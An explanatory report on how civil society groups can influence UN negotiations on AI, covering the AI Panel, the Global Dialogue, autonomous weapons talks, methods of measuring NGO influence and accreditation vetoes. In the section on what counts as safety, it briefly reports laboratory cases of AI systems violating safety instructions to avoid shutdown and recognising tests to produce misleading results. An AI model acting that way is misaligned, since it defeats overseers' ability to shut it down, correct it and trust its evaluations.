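# When civil society organisations change the outcome of international AI negotiations

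## What is there for civil society to influence at the UN on AI?

Civil society organisations, such as human rights groups, disarmament campaigns and research institutes, are non-governmental bodies that try to affect public decisions. The United Nations calls them non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and also counts business associations as NGOs, so a software industry lobby and a charity that campaigns against autonomous weapons may attend a meeting on the same terms. Governments make the decisions, and an outside organisation has influence only if it causes an outcome that governments would not have reached without it. Access, meaning opportunities to reach the people who decide, is far easier to get than influence.

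The UN now has two bodies dedicated to artificial intelligence (AI), a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, and neither can make rules. An older treaty on conventional weapons can produce binding law on one military use of AI, but only when no participating state objects. What an organisation can hope to change depends a good deal on which forum it approaches and how early it gets involved.

### The Panel and the Dialogue

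In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they promised to create both bodies. The General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, settled the details on 26 August 2025 in Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not on behalf of a government or employer. The Secretary-General runs an open call for candidates and recommends a list to the General Assembly, which appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN staff may not serve, and members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality. Their main task is to write an annual report synthesising existing research on AI's opportunities,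 risks and impacts. They may also write thematic briefs. The co-chairs update the Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year.

The Assembly wanted the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can therefore report that methods for testing AI systems are weak, but it cannot tell governments to require tests. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel rules out any role in setting rules, enforcing standards or prescribing policy. It also states that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line. An NGO has little to gain from lobbying delegates over the AI Panel's wording, because delegates do not control it. It would have to persuade the scientists. The only way the resolution provides for this is informal consultation with external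 experts, which no organisation has a right to.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Each year the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country. They identify the main topics and afterwards write a summary, which is not negotiated by states and is not binding. The first Dialogue met in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

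The Assembly set a harder task for the second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027. The co-chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, taking into account earlier summaries and contributions from other stakeholders. These understandings are the closest thing in the resolution to a negotiated text. They will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, scheduled for September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Writing for the Center on International Cooperation, Joris de Mooij (2026) argues in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* that the consultations will set a precedent for what the Dialogue becomes beyond its current mandate. If so, outside groups could also affect the future shape of the two bodies, but they have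 little time to do so.

### The military exclusion and the weapons convention

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI. Diplomats tightened this limit as they drafted the resolution in the summer of 2025. The second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), only described the Global Digital Compact as an agreement about the non-military domain. The third United Nations draft (2025) applied the limit to the resolution itself. The fourth United Nations draft (2025), of 17 July, extended it to all activities of both bodies, and the final text kept that extension.

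The change in wording had practical effects. The Panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), left out military applications, lethal autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. This suggests that a group can bring the Panel evidence about a lone attacker who uses AI to make a pathogen, but probably not about a state's weapons programme.

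Autonomous weapons have a separate forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the CCW consists of a framework treaty and five protocols, each of which prohibits or restricts a type of weapon or deals with its remnants. Any state party may propose a further protocol. In 1995 the parties adopted one that banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them, a precedent that campaigners would like to repeat. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The parties, which numbered 128 in November 2026, decide by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision by objecting.

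### Where a negotiation can change course

A multilateral negotiation usually has six stages: agenda-setting, agreeing a mandate, drafting, bargaining, adoption and implementation. The stages overlap, and diplomats sometimes have to go back a step. An outside group can change different things at each stage.

At the agenda stage, states decide whether to discuss a problem and what to call it. In the CCW, only a state party can propose a protocol, so an NGO that wants one needs a government to propose it. The Dialogue is more open to outside groups. Before the 2026 meeting, the United Nations invited academics, companies and civil society to submit views on its themes, and let stakeholders apply to co-chair a thematic discussion. A group that succeeds at this stage gets a subject discussed, or gets a session devoted to it.

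A mandate is the text in which states set what a body may discuss or negotiate, and by when. Its exact wording matters a great deal. From 2024 to 2026, the CCW expert group worked under instructions to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria argued at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that another mandate to deliberate would settle nothing, and asked for one to negotiate. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussions. Two months later the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, because some of them had objected to the word "negotiate", as AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). An NGO can suggest the verb,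 the scope or the deadline to a sympathetic delegation, but it may not be in the room when states decide on them. *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records that states discussed the expert group's new mandate in 2023 only behind closed doors.

Drafting produces the text that everyone else has to amend, and procedural rules can formalise this advantage. Under the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) for the CCW, the expert group's drafts became the conference's "basic proposals", while any other proposal normally had to be submitted in writing, with copies to all delegations by the day before. In the recent weapons talks, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wrote a "rolling text", which he revised from round to round, and received working papers from observers as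 well as states. Observers may attend, and sometimes speak or submit papers, but have no part in the decision. In the CCW, they include states outside the treaty, international organisations and civil society groups. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, describes an online consultation that in den Bosch held with observers in January 2026 to present changes to the text. Civil society groups can probably get a definition or a sentence into the text most easily at this stage, before governments have committed themselves to a version.

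Diplomats negotiating a draft put square brackets around words that at least one delegation has not accepted, and often leave rival wordings side by side. If "shall" and "should" are both in brackets before "report serious incidents", states disagree over whether reporting will be a duty or a recommendation. States then trade concessions until they have removed the brackets. An outside group can affect which words stay by giving a delegation an argument or by making a deletion embarrassing for a government at home.

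Civil society often has to influence negotiations from outside the room. Under the same draft rules of 2006, the conference could close its plenary to negotiate proposals, and working groups generally met in private. NGOs could attend the public meetings, make papers available at their own cost, and speak in plenary if the presiding officer invited them and the meeting approved. The International Committee of the Red Cross, by contrast, could also take part in the deliberations of the smaller bodies, where much of the bargaining happens.

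Whether a text is adopted depends on the forum's decision rule. In the General Assembly a vote is always possible. Only members who vote yes or no count as voting, according to a UN note for the World Conference on Disaster Risk Reduction, so abstaining does not block a text. The UN General Assembly record lists Resolution 79/325 as adopted without a vote, but a lone objector could not have stopped it. In the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a lone objector can block adoption, which gives reluctant states leverage until the end of negotiations. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the experts' text at the last minute, and that important paragraphs were gone. An NGO cannot remove a veto, but it can make using one politically harder or urge willing states to take the matter to another forum.

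The last stage civil society can influence is implementation. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, and acceptance can lag. By July 2023, 126 states had joined the CCW, but only 97 had accepted its 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war. Outside groups can press the remaining states to accept a protocol and can document breaches.

The new AI bodies skip much of this sequence. Governments do not bargain over the Panel's report or adopt the co-chairs' summary. Only the common understandings due in 2027 will require them to agree on a text, and the Assembly did not specify whether that means unanimity or something less. No single state has a formal veto over a sentence that an NGO wants in a co-chairs' summary, but that sentence will carry much less weight than one governments have agreed on.

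### What counts as safety

UN diplomats use the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI loosely enough to cover almost any defect in a system. Groups that campaign on AI safety use "safety" more narrowly, to refer to two kinds of risk. The first is catastrophic misuse, in which someone uses AI to cause harm on a very large scale, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. The second is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. These groups want testing before and after release, and incident reporting, under which developers tell an authority when a system has caused serious harm or nearly done so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out a similar technical agenda, with separate headings for system evaluations, loss-of-control risk and secure infrastructure for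 testing.

These concerns fall within the Panel's mandate as long as they are civilian. The Panel warned in its preliminary report that advanced systems may let novices misuse AI in biotechnology and cybersecurity, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It noted laboratory cases in which systems violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. It also found that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results in them, which weakens the evidence a regulator would rely on. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said in a United Nations (2026) press release that scientists cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow.

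Most governments come to the Dialogue with other priorities. These include human rights (surveillance, discrimination, child protection and redress), development (using AI for health, education and growth) and access to computing power, data, skills and models. Access is very unequal, and the Panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the first Dialogue, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that developing countries worry about a divide they may never close.

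*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns, compares the statements delegations made at that meeting. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Access to technology was the recurring theme, and the three scholars found very little on where states could act to keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. The co-chairs' summary has the same emphasis. Its four areas of emerging convergence, as listed on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, are development, the AI divides, human rights with child protection, and international cooperation, and do not include catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

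The agendas can also conflict. The Assembly listed open-source software and open AI models among the Dialogue's topics. Open models widen access, but a developer who has released one cannot recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. Elsewhere the agendas overlap. The organisers of the 2026 meeting grouped human oversight, which bears directly on loss of control, with human rights, and paired safe AI with the compatibility of national rules. In CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups asked for a single list of prohibitions, ranging from biometric mass surveillance and social scoring to AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. They also included the use of AI for lethal force, although the Dialogue has no mandate to discuss military uses.

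## How can anyone tell that a campaign changed the result?

Saying that a campaign influenced a negotiation is a claim about cause. Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015) note in *NGO Influence in International Organizations* that researchers cannot measure influence directly, because nobody can observe the causal links. Nobody can rerun a conference without the campaigners either, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened in their absence. Many measure something easier instead.

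Studies of civil society's influence often measure access. *Civil society in global health policymaking*, a review article, defines influence largely as being well positioned inside decision-making bodies, with invitations to board meetings and a right to help write and vote on policy. A seat makes influence more likely, but a group can hold one for years and lose every vote. Counting briefings, papers and side events also fails to show whether a group changed the result. Andresen and Gulbrandsen note in *The role of green NGOs in promoting climate compliance* that studies have often confused influence with NGOs' access, activities or resources.

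Whether a group got what it wanted is weak evidence of whether it influenced the result. A treaty's requirement for developers to report serious AI incidents could be rated from 0 to 10 for strictness. If a safety charity demands a 10 and states adopt a 4, but would have adopted a 1 without the charity, it has missed its goal by six points and still moved the result by three. If a business association asks for a 4 after states have already settled on 4, it gets everything it asked for without influencing the result. Some groups work only to stop an opponent from weakening a text. If they succeed, the text stays as it was, so there is no visible change to credit them with.

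### Betsill and Corell's method

The political scientists Michele Betsill and Elisabeth Corell developed a method for identifying NGO influence in environmental negotiations, and many later studies use it. In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (2001), they hold that influence has occurred when NGOs intentionally transmit information that alters negotiators' behaviour. A researcher therefore needs evidence that the group communicated something and that negotiators then acted differently.

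Betsill and Corell ask for several types of data from several sources, so that no finding depends on one person's memory. Researchers compare drafts and position papers, interview people on both sides and sit in on meetings. In *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors in the Post-Kyoto Protocol Climate*, Rietig (2011) used this method to study academics at the UN climate talks. She observed 84 meetings and briefings, interviewed 13 academics and 21 government representatives, and surveyed 36 academics.

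The researcher looks for an effect on five indicators:

- **Issue framing:** whether negotiators came to understand the problem differently.
- **Agenda-setting:** whether the subject came up for negotiation, or came up earlier.
- **Positions of key states:** whether a government that mattered to the outcome changed what it asked for or would accept.
- **Procedural provisions of the final text:** for example, whether the agreement gives NGOs a role in later decisions.
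- **Substantive provisions of the final text:** whether the obligations themselves reflect what the group wanted.

A group's influence is low if it tried to shape the negotiating process or the final text but did neither. It is medium if the group shaped the process, meaning the framing, the agenda or the positions of states. It is high if the group shaped the process and a researcher can also link its participation to the final text.

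On this scale, a group can have medium influence on a treaty it did not change. Rietig recounts that at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, heads of state discarded the long text their diplomats had prepared, and a small group of states drafted a replacement. An NGO that had earlier changed a key state's position on the discarded text would still score medium, even though it did not change what governments agreed. Anyone who claims that a group had influence should therefore specify whether it influenced the process or the result.

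Researchers use process tracing to connect a group's activity to an effect. They reconstruct the chain of events and look for evidence at each link. For a sentence in a treaty, the chain might run from an NGO's email to a delegation, to that delegation's written proposal, to the chair's next draft, to the last objector giving way. *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation*, from the development research institute IIED, gives an example from Uganda, where a network of organisations wanted the national wildlife authority to increase a fee. The authority became worried when the network's research linked illegal activity in a wildlife park to discontent over how the authority shared revenue. The network's suggestion alone had not moved it to act. An evaluator who only compared the situation before and after would have credited the network without learning how it succeeded, which another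 campaign would want to know.

Process tracing has to go together with a counterfactual, a reasoned estimate of what would have happened without the group. Earlier drafts, the positions states held before the campaign, and the fate of similar proposals that nobody campaigned for can all inform this estimate. It becomes difficult when an outcome is over-determined, meaning that it had several causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose that an NGO coalition and a bloc of forty governments both insist on an article, and that either could have secured it alone. The article would still appear if either were absent, so a strict test credits neither. Betsill and Corell designed their framework to control for this problem. It also becomes more tractable if the question is narrower than whether the NGOs secured the whole article, such as whether they brought it forward by a year or got "shall" into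 it where states would have settled for "should".

Researchers can compare negotiations because the indicators stay the same. *A Comparative Look at NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (Corell and Betsill, 2001) applied the indicators to the Desertification Convention and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Contributors to *NGO Diplomacy*, a 2008 book that Betsill and Corell edited, applied the framework to further cases. They found that factors including coordination among NGOs, access to the negotiations and alliances with key states explained differences in influence.

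The method typically goes wrong by producing a persuasive story with a missing link. When states bargain in private, the most important step may leave no record, and a researcher who knows how the talks ended can easily select the steps that lead to that outcome. White and Phillips (2012), in a guide to attributing cause when there are few cases to study, treat the biases of interviewees and evaluators as separate problems. Rietig adds that climate negotiators handle many issues at once and trade them against each other, so a finding about one constituency on one issue gives only limited insight into its influence on the whole negotiation.

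### Two quicker measures

Preference attainment compares what a group demanded with what the final text contains. It needs only documents, so a researcher can score hundreds of organisations in the same way. Its typical error is to credit a group for a result that others brought about, as with the business association that asked for a 4. It also underrates groups that made a heavy defeat less severe, and gives high scores to those that ask only for what is already likely.

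The other shortcut is to ask NGOs to rate their own impact, as Tallberg and colleagues did in a survey of more than 400 of them, or to ask delegates which groups mattered. NGOs may overstate their impact because they need to show donors and members that their work is effective. groundWork's *Civil society perseveres in the face of a deeply flawed Plastics Treaty* credits the expertise of Indigenous peoples, waste pickers, scientists and campaigners with being "instrumental in shifting the narrative" on plastic from marine litter to the whole life cycle. That may well be true, but an environmental organisation's account of its own side's success cannot establish it. Business groups may have an incentive to understate their influence, since boasting about it invites opponents to organise. People can also be mistaken, as when a campaigner remembers her own meeting with a delegate but never hears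 that the delegate's finance ministry called too.

Organisations' ratings of their own influence have some value. Tallberg and colleagues cite a study of the Danish parliament in which survey answers correlated strongly with documentary measures of influence. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures can be wrong about cause in the same way. An organisation that asks for something most governments already want will probably get it, and will probably believe that its campaign was the reason.

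Whether NGOs appear to have influenced a negotiation can depend on how influence is measured. *The Role of NGOs in International Climate Governance* (Giese, 2017), an undergraduate thesis, compares two scholars' accounts of the 1992 climate convention. Arts, who relied on participants' perceptions, concluded that NGOs had not influenced the convention's outcome or substance. Newell, who looked at agenda-setting and public opinion, reported that governments had noticed NGOs leading the public to expect a convention ready to sign in Rio de Janeiro that June. Both findings could be true if NGOs added to the pressure to finish on time but had little effect on the wording.

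### The trouble with famous successes

Much of the evidence on NGO influence comes from campaigns that won. Tallberg and colleagues find many studies of individual campaigns but few comparisons between them. They say the examples scholars cite most often include the campaigns for a landmine ban and for the International Criminal Court. Suppose twenty coalitions used the same tactics and two got a treaty. A scholar who studies only those two will find the tactics in both and may conclude that they work, even though the other eighteen coalitions used them and failed.

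Evaluators can reduce this bias by choosing cases before they know which ones look impressive. Under *Process Tracing*, a draft protocol from the charity Oxfam GB, the charity draws a random sample each year of projects that are closing or mature enough to judge, and uses process tracing to evaluate those that tried to influence policy. Academics rarely have a list of campaigns to sample from, but they can at least ask whether anything changed before asking who was responsible. In *Assessing the Impact of NGO Advocacy Campaigns on World Bank Projects*, Fox and Brown first asked whether the Bank had actually begun to reform its social and environmental actions, and then what part advocacy groups and grassroots protest had played.

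### A worked case: loss and damage

In climate diplomacy, "loss and damage" refers to harm that people do not prevent or adapt to, such as the loss of land to a rising sea. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 covers it in a separate article, Article 8. Allan and Hadden (2017), in *Exploring the framing power of NGOs in global climate politics*, examine how NGOs contributed to that outcome. A separate article was a central demand of many NGOs at the Paris conference, so they would score very well on preference attainment.

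NGOs demanded a separate article on loss and damage because opponents had tried to fold it into adaptation, the part of climate policy about coping with a changed climate, where it would have had less standing of its own. Three years after Paris, *Walking Back From Paris*, an article in the Climate Action Network's newsletter ECO, was still reminding delegates that Article 8 comes "after – and not under" the article on adaptation. NGOs also began presenting loss and damage as a question of justice, which let them mobilise more people.

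The Paris Agreement gave loss and damage its own article, Article 8, which also brought an existing body, the Warsaw International Mechanism, into the agreement, according to Climate Focus' *Loss and Damage In the Paris Agreement* (2016). But vulnerable countries did not get a right to be paid, as governments stated in the decision adopting the agreement that Article 8 provides no basis for liability or compensation. A fund followed only in 2023, and the University of Copenhagen's CAPE (2025) reports that there is still no agreed definition of loss and damage.

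One check is whether states were already making the demand before the campaign grew. Loss and Damage Collaboration's *Tactical opposition* recounts that Vanuatu, a small Pacific island state, proposed in 1991 that wealthy countries pay for damage from sea-level rise. According to CSSN, a network of social scientists who study climate politics (2023), small island states again proposed a compensation mechanism between 2008 and 2013 and formed a coalition with the least developed countries and the African group. They arrived with text already drafted, and the much larger Group of 77 and China later backed them. Their opponents weakened the texts for the Warsaw mechanism and withdrew funding from organisations that were advancing the issue. CSSN places the rise in NGO and media attention in 2014 and 2015, when vulnerable states already had a coalition behind the demand and the Warsaw mechanism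 in place.

Another explanation gives pressure a smaller role. *Framing Loss and Damage in the UNFCCC Negotiations* examines why the United States and other opponents accepted the Warsaw mechanism in 2013. Some parties had talked about liability and compensation, others about risk and insurance, and the two framings merged into a vaguer one that each side could interpret in its own way. If similar ambiguity made Article 8 of the Paris Agreement acceptable, wealthy states may have signed partly because it committed them to little.

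**What remains attributable to NGOs.** Allan and Hadden identify two routes by which the justice framing helped. It attracted media attention, which raised the stakes for states if they left the issue out of the agreement. It also helped NGOs form alliances with vulnerable countries and with one another, which strengthened the bargaining. Allan and Hadden do not claim that NGO advocacy was sufficient to produce the article. Scored on Betsill and Corell's indicators, the NGOs' part looks roughly like this:

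| Indicator | Likely effect of NGOs |
|---|---|
| Issue framing | Strong: more media coverage and wider mobilisation followed the turn to justice |
| Agenda-setting | Weak: states had raised the subject in 1991 and kept returning to it |
| Positions of key states | Plausible for vulnerable countries, which gained allies; harder to show for opponents |
| Procedural provisions | None claimed |
| Substantive provisions | Partial: a separate article, which vulnerable states also had reason to want, and no compensation |

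That is medium influence, with some case for high. So many governments already backed the issue that the Paris Agreement would probably have mentioned loss and damage in some form without the NGOs. The NGOs more likely affected whether it got a separate article, Article 8. According to ECO's *All Promises*, the United States, the European Union and Australia would later "rather forget" that article. If so, opponents seem to have given way without being persuaded, though ECO speaks for campaigners.

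Even this estimate depends on telling NGOs and states apart. NTS Insight notes that the conservation organisation WWF supplied small island states with technical and legal expertise, so some demands that appear to come from states may have started with an NGO. Loss and Damage Collaboration's *A conversation between friends* features Hafij Khan, who has directed an NGO and helped coordinate the least developed countries' work on loss and damage. Researchers will underestimate NGO influence if they treat everything vulnerable states said as a cause separate from NGOs, but will overestimate it if they count Khan's work for governments as NGO influence.

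### Five questions for a claim of influence

1. **What exactly changed, and in which document?** The answer should be a word in a draft, an item on an agenda, a government's stated position or a provision in an adopted text. "Raising awareness" is too vague to check.
2. **Did the group ask for the change beforehand, and did the request reach someone who could act on it?** Dated submissions and successive drafts are the best evidence. If the wording was in the draft before the group proposed it, the claim fails.
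3. **Who else wanted it, and since when?** This includes states, companies, scientists and officials. If a large bloc of governments had demanded the same thing for years, the group needs to show what it added.
4. **What would probably have happened without the group?** The estimate should refer to something observable, such as the previous draft or a similar proposal that had no campaign behind it.
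5. **Does anyone without a stake in the group's reputation confirm the account?** A delegate who opposed the change is a better witness than the group's annual report.

If the first three answers are well supported but the fourth is a guess, it is fair to conclude that the group contributed to the result, and that nobody knows whether the result would have been the same without it.

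## Who is let in, and who decides?

Governments decide which civil society organisations can take part in a UN negotiation. An organisation can seek consultative status, a lasting relationship with the UN that takes more than half a year to obtain at best, or it can ask for accreditation to a single conference or working group. In some recent security talks, any single state could refuse that accreditation without giving a reason, and Russia has used this power against dozens of organisations.

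### Consultative status

Article 71 of the UN Charter lets the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a UN body of elected member states, consult NGOs. ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996) sets the current rules and creates three categories. General status is for large organisations with members in many countries and an interest in most of the Council's work. Special status is for organisations with expertise in a few of the Council's fields, and would suit most groups that work on AI. The Roster lists organisations that the UN may want to consult occasionally.

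| Right | General | Special | Roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend public meetings | Yes | Yes | In their own field |
| Propose agenda items | Yes | No | No |
| Written statement to the Council | 2,000 words | 500 words | 500 words, if invited |
| Written statement to its commissions | 2,000 words | 1,500 words | 1,500 words, if invited |
| Speak to the Council | If the Committee on NGOs recommends it and the Council agrees | Only on subjects that no subsidiary body covers | No provision |

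The UN normally circulates only a summary of any statement that exceeds the limit.

An application goes through these steps:

1. The organisation shows that it has existed for at least two years, has a headquarters and a democratically adopted constitution, and is open about its funding, including any money from governments.
2. It applies by 1 June to be considered the following year.
3. The Committee on NGOs, made up of 19 states that ECOSOC elects, examines the application. If the organisation works in only one country, the Committee consults that country's government. The applicant may answer objections.
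4. The Committee makes a recommendation and ECOSOC decides.
5. The organisation names its representatives, who can then get UN passes, as CoNGO's *How to Get NGO Voice Heard, Presence Registered, and Expertise Shared* explains.

Applications often stall at the third step. The Committee can defer a decision, typically because a member has asked the applicant another question, and the 1996 rules set no limit on how often it may do so. A deferred applicant has no refusal to contest. In 2022 the United States asked for a vote on five organisations that had faced long deferrals. ISHR, a human rights group that monitors the Committee, reports in *Attempted vote to grant 5 deferred NGOs defeated* that China, India, Cuba and others replied that they needed more time to prepare. Russia then moved to adjourn the debate, and won by nine votes to six with one abstention.

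Organisations can also lose their status for a pattern of "unsubstantiated or politically motivated acts" against member states. This rule may make some groups careful about which governments they criticise.

### Accreditation to a single process

Consultative status gives NGOs rights in ECOSOC and its subsidiary bodies. NGLS Roundup's *ECOSOC Concludes NGO Review* (1996) reported that ECOSOC asked the General Assembly to look at NGO participation in the rest of the UN. New processes often set their own terms for participation. The Global Dialogue on AI, for example, has its own registration.

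ECOSOC's 1996 rules for UN conferences are fairly generous. Organisations with consultative status normally get in if they ask. Others apply by sending the conference secretariat details of their activities, funding and leadership. States have 14 days to comment, and the applicant may reply. The secretariat then makes a recommendation to the committee of states preparing the conference, which has 24 hours to decide. If the committee misses the deadline, the organisation gets interim accreditation, so delay helps the applicant, unlike in the Committee on NGOs, where it helps the applicant's opponents.

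Under the much harsher no-objection procedure, the secretariat circulates a list of applicants, and each is admitted unless a state objects by a deadline. States do not vote, so one objection can exclude an organisation even if a hundred governments want it admitted. The chair of a UN working group on ammunition set out a typical version in a letter to member states (OEWG on ammunition, 2022). Organisations with consultative status could observe the group's open sessions automatically, while others could do so only if no state objected.

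### The cyber security talks

The clearest record of how states use this procedure comes from the UN's open-ended working group on cyber security, which was open to all member states and met from 2021 to 2025 to discuss how governments should behave in cyberspace. Russia had initiated the format, which gave many companies and NGOs their first access to UN talks on the subject. Russia then held up agreement on the terms of that access for most of 2021, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 10*. The dispute was still unresolved in March 2022, and Digital Watch's *UN OEWG 2021-2025 2nd substantive session* (2022) reports that it kept states from adopting a programme of work. The chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, suspended the formal session and continued informally.

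Gafoor proposed a compromise on 20 April 2022. States accepted it by a silence procedure, in which a text passes if nobody objects in time. According to Digital Watch's *OEWG agrees on modalities of stakeholder participation*, organisations with consultative status only had to tell the secretariat that they wanted to attend, but states could object to any others. The rule encouraged states to object "judiciously". Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian NGO, says an objecting state could choose whether to give its reasons. Admitted organisations attended as observers and could speak in a dedicated session and send written submissions.

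CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns* (2022) reported that 54 of the 86 organisations that applied without consultative status got in. Another 17 entered through their consultative status, which no state could veto. The 32 excluded organisations included Microsoft, the think tank Chatham House, and FIRST, an association of the teams that respond to cyberattacks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rocky Road to Cyber Norms at the United Nations* attributes 27 of the objections to Russia. According to Pytlak's *Cyber Peace & Security Monitor, Vol. 2, No. 7* (2022), Ukraine objected to a few organisations based in Russia and explained why, while Russia objected to all the other excluded organisations and gave no reason.

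That December, the Russian Federation (2022) defended its approach, telling the group that it examined each applicant's record and that some supposedly independent experts distorted facts and carried out "political orders". It gave the example of an index of national cyber power that portrayed Russia as an organiser of attacks. It also complained that other governments blocked organisations merely because of the country they came from. Ukraine's objections give that complaint some basis, although there were only about five.

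The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Industry Perspective Rejected* records that this coalition of technology companies learned on 30 June, less than four weeks before the next session, that it had been vetoed. It joined other organisations in signing a letter, with 28 signatories according to CADE, that asked the chair, Gafoor, to reconsider. The letter had little chance of working, because a single objection was enough to exclude an organisation, whatever the chair thought.

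Informal meetings were more useful, because Gafoor could open them to organisations without accreditation. In December 2022 even Russia thanked him for one, since it had allowed several Russian organisations to take part. In May 2024 he held a week of meetings in New York that, according to the OEWG (2024), were open to all stakeholders. Organisations excluded from the formal sessions therefore still had some contact with delegates.

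### The permanent mechanism

In 2026 a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, took over from the working group. States agreed its participation rules by consensus in 2025, and UNODA publishes them. Accreditation now lasts for a five-year cycle, so organisations no longer face a possible veto every year. A state that objects must tell the chair but still need not give reasons. The chair shares whatever she learns with all member states, which makes objections more visible. She has up to three months to look for a solution. She can then propose admitting the organisation anyway, but only if there is consensus, so the objecting state keeps its veto.

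States used their power to object more than before. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied in April 2026, and that Russia alone objected to 43. Hakmeh and Kaspar both belong to organisations that were among the 50, but the Dutch delegation gave the same figures to the first plenary on 20 July. The EU (2026) put the number of applicants at 70, perhaps because it left out organisations with consultative status. It is less clear than in 2022 whether that status still protects an organisation, because the chair circulated all the applications, including those from organisations with the status, and treated each as approved unless a state objected.

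United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, telling the plenary that she had consulted the eight objecting states and suggested that they talk to the organisations concerned. All eight stood by their objections, and none of the organisations was accredited. Russia said that those it had refused either made unfounded accusations that states had carried out cyberattacks or spread politicised propaganda. Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, is ordinary work for many security researchers, so a government can use the first ground to exclude people for the expertise that makes them useful. Poland replied that a research centre at the University of Łódź had done neither, and the United Kingdom pointed out that Russia had blocked six organisations that took part in the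 previous talks.

Russia's critics have used the veto too. EU members jointly objected to Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, because of its links to Russia's security service, the FSB. Unlike most objecting states, they published their reasons, but the company, like every other organisation that was vetoed, had no right of appeal. Kiribati, a small Pacific state, made perhaps the most practical case against unexplained objections. It said that countries with few experts of their own depend on the kinds of organisations that others were excluding, and that concerns can often be resolved once they are stated.

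Excluded organisations again looked for other ways to take part. More than 30 organisations and experts signed Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), which asked governments to explain their objections and to challenge excessive ones in the plenary. On the same day, 17 July, the APC (2026), a network of digital rights groups, addressed López in an online meeting for stakeholders. The signatories also insisted that objections do not apply to the Mechanism's thematic groups. UNODA lists these groups' meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026, and their mandate includes technical experts and other stakeholders.

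States disagree about whether organisations need accreditation to take part in the thematic groups. Canada, the United Kingdom and several others hold that the groups are informal and need no accreditation. Iran wants only accredited organisations to brief them. China also wants the plenary's rules to apply, and argues that governments will otherwise treat the groups as little more than a workshop and leave their conclusions out of the final document. China's argument is self-serving, but the trade-off is real, because states may be more willing to open a meeting when its results bind them less. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, still lists accreditation among the matters needing further discussion.

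### Why security bodies stay more closed

The vetoes run against a long trend. International organisations were once open only to governments, but virtually all of them now involve NGOs, businesses or scientific experts at some level. *The Opening Up of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2013) traces this change through case studies and statistical analysis of outsiders' access to almost 300 international bodies between 1950 and 2010, covering different policy areas, functions and world regions.

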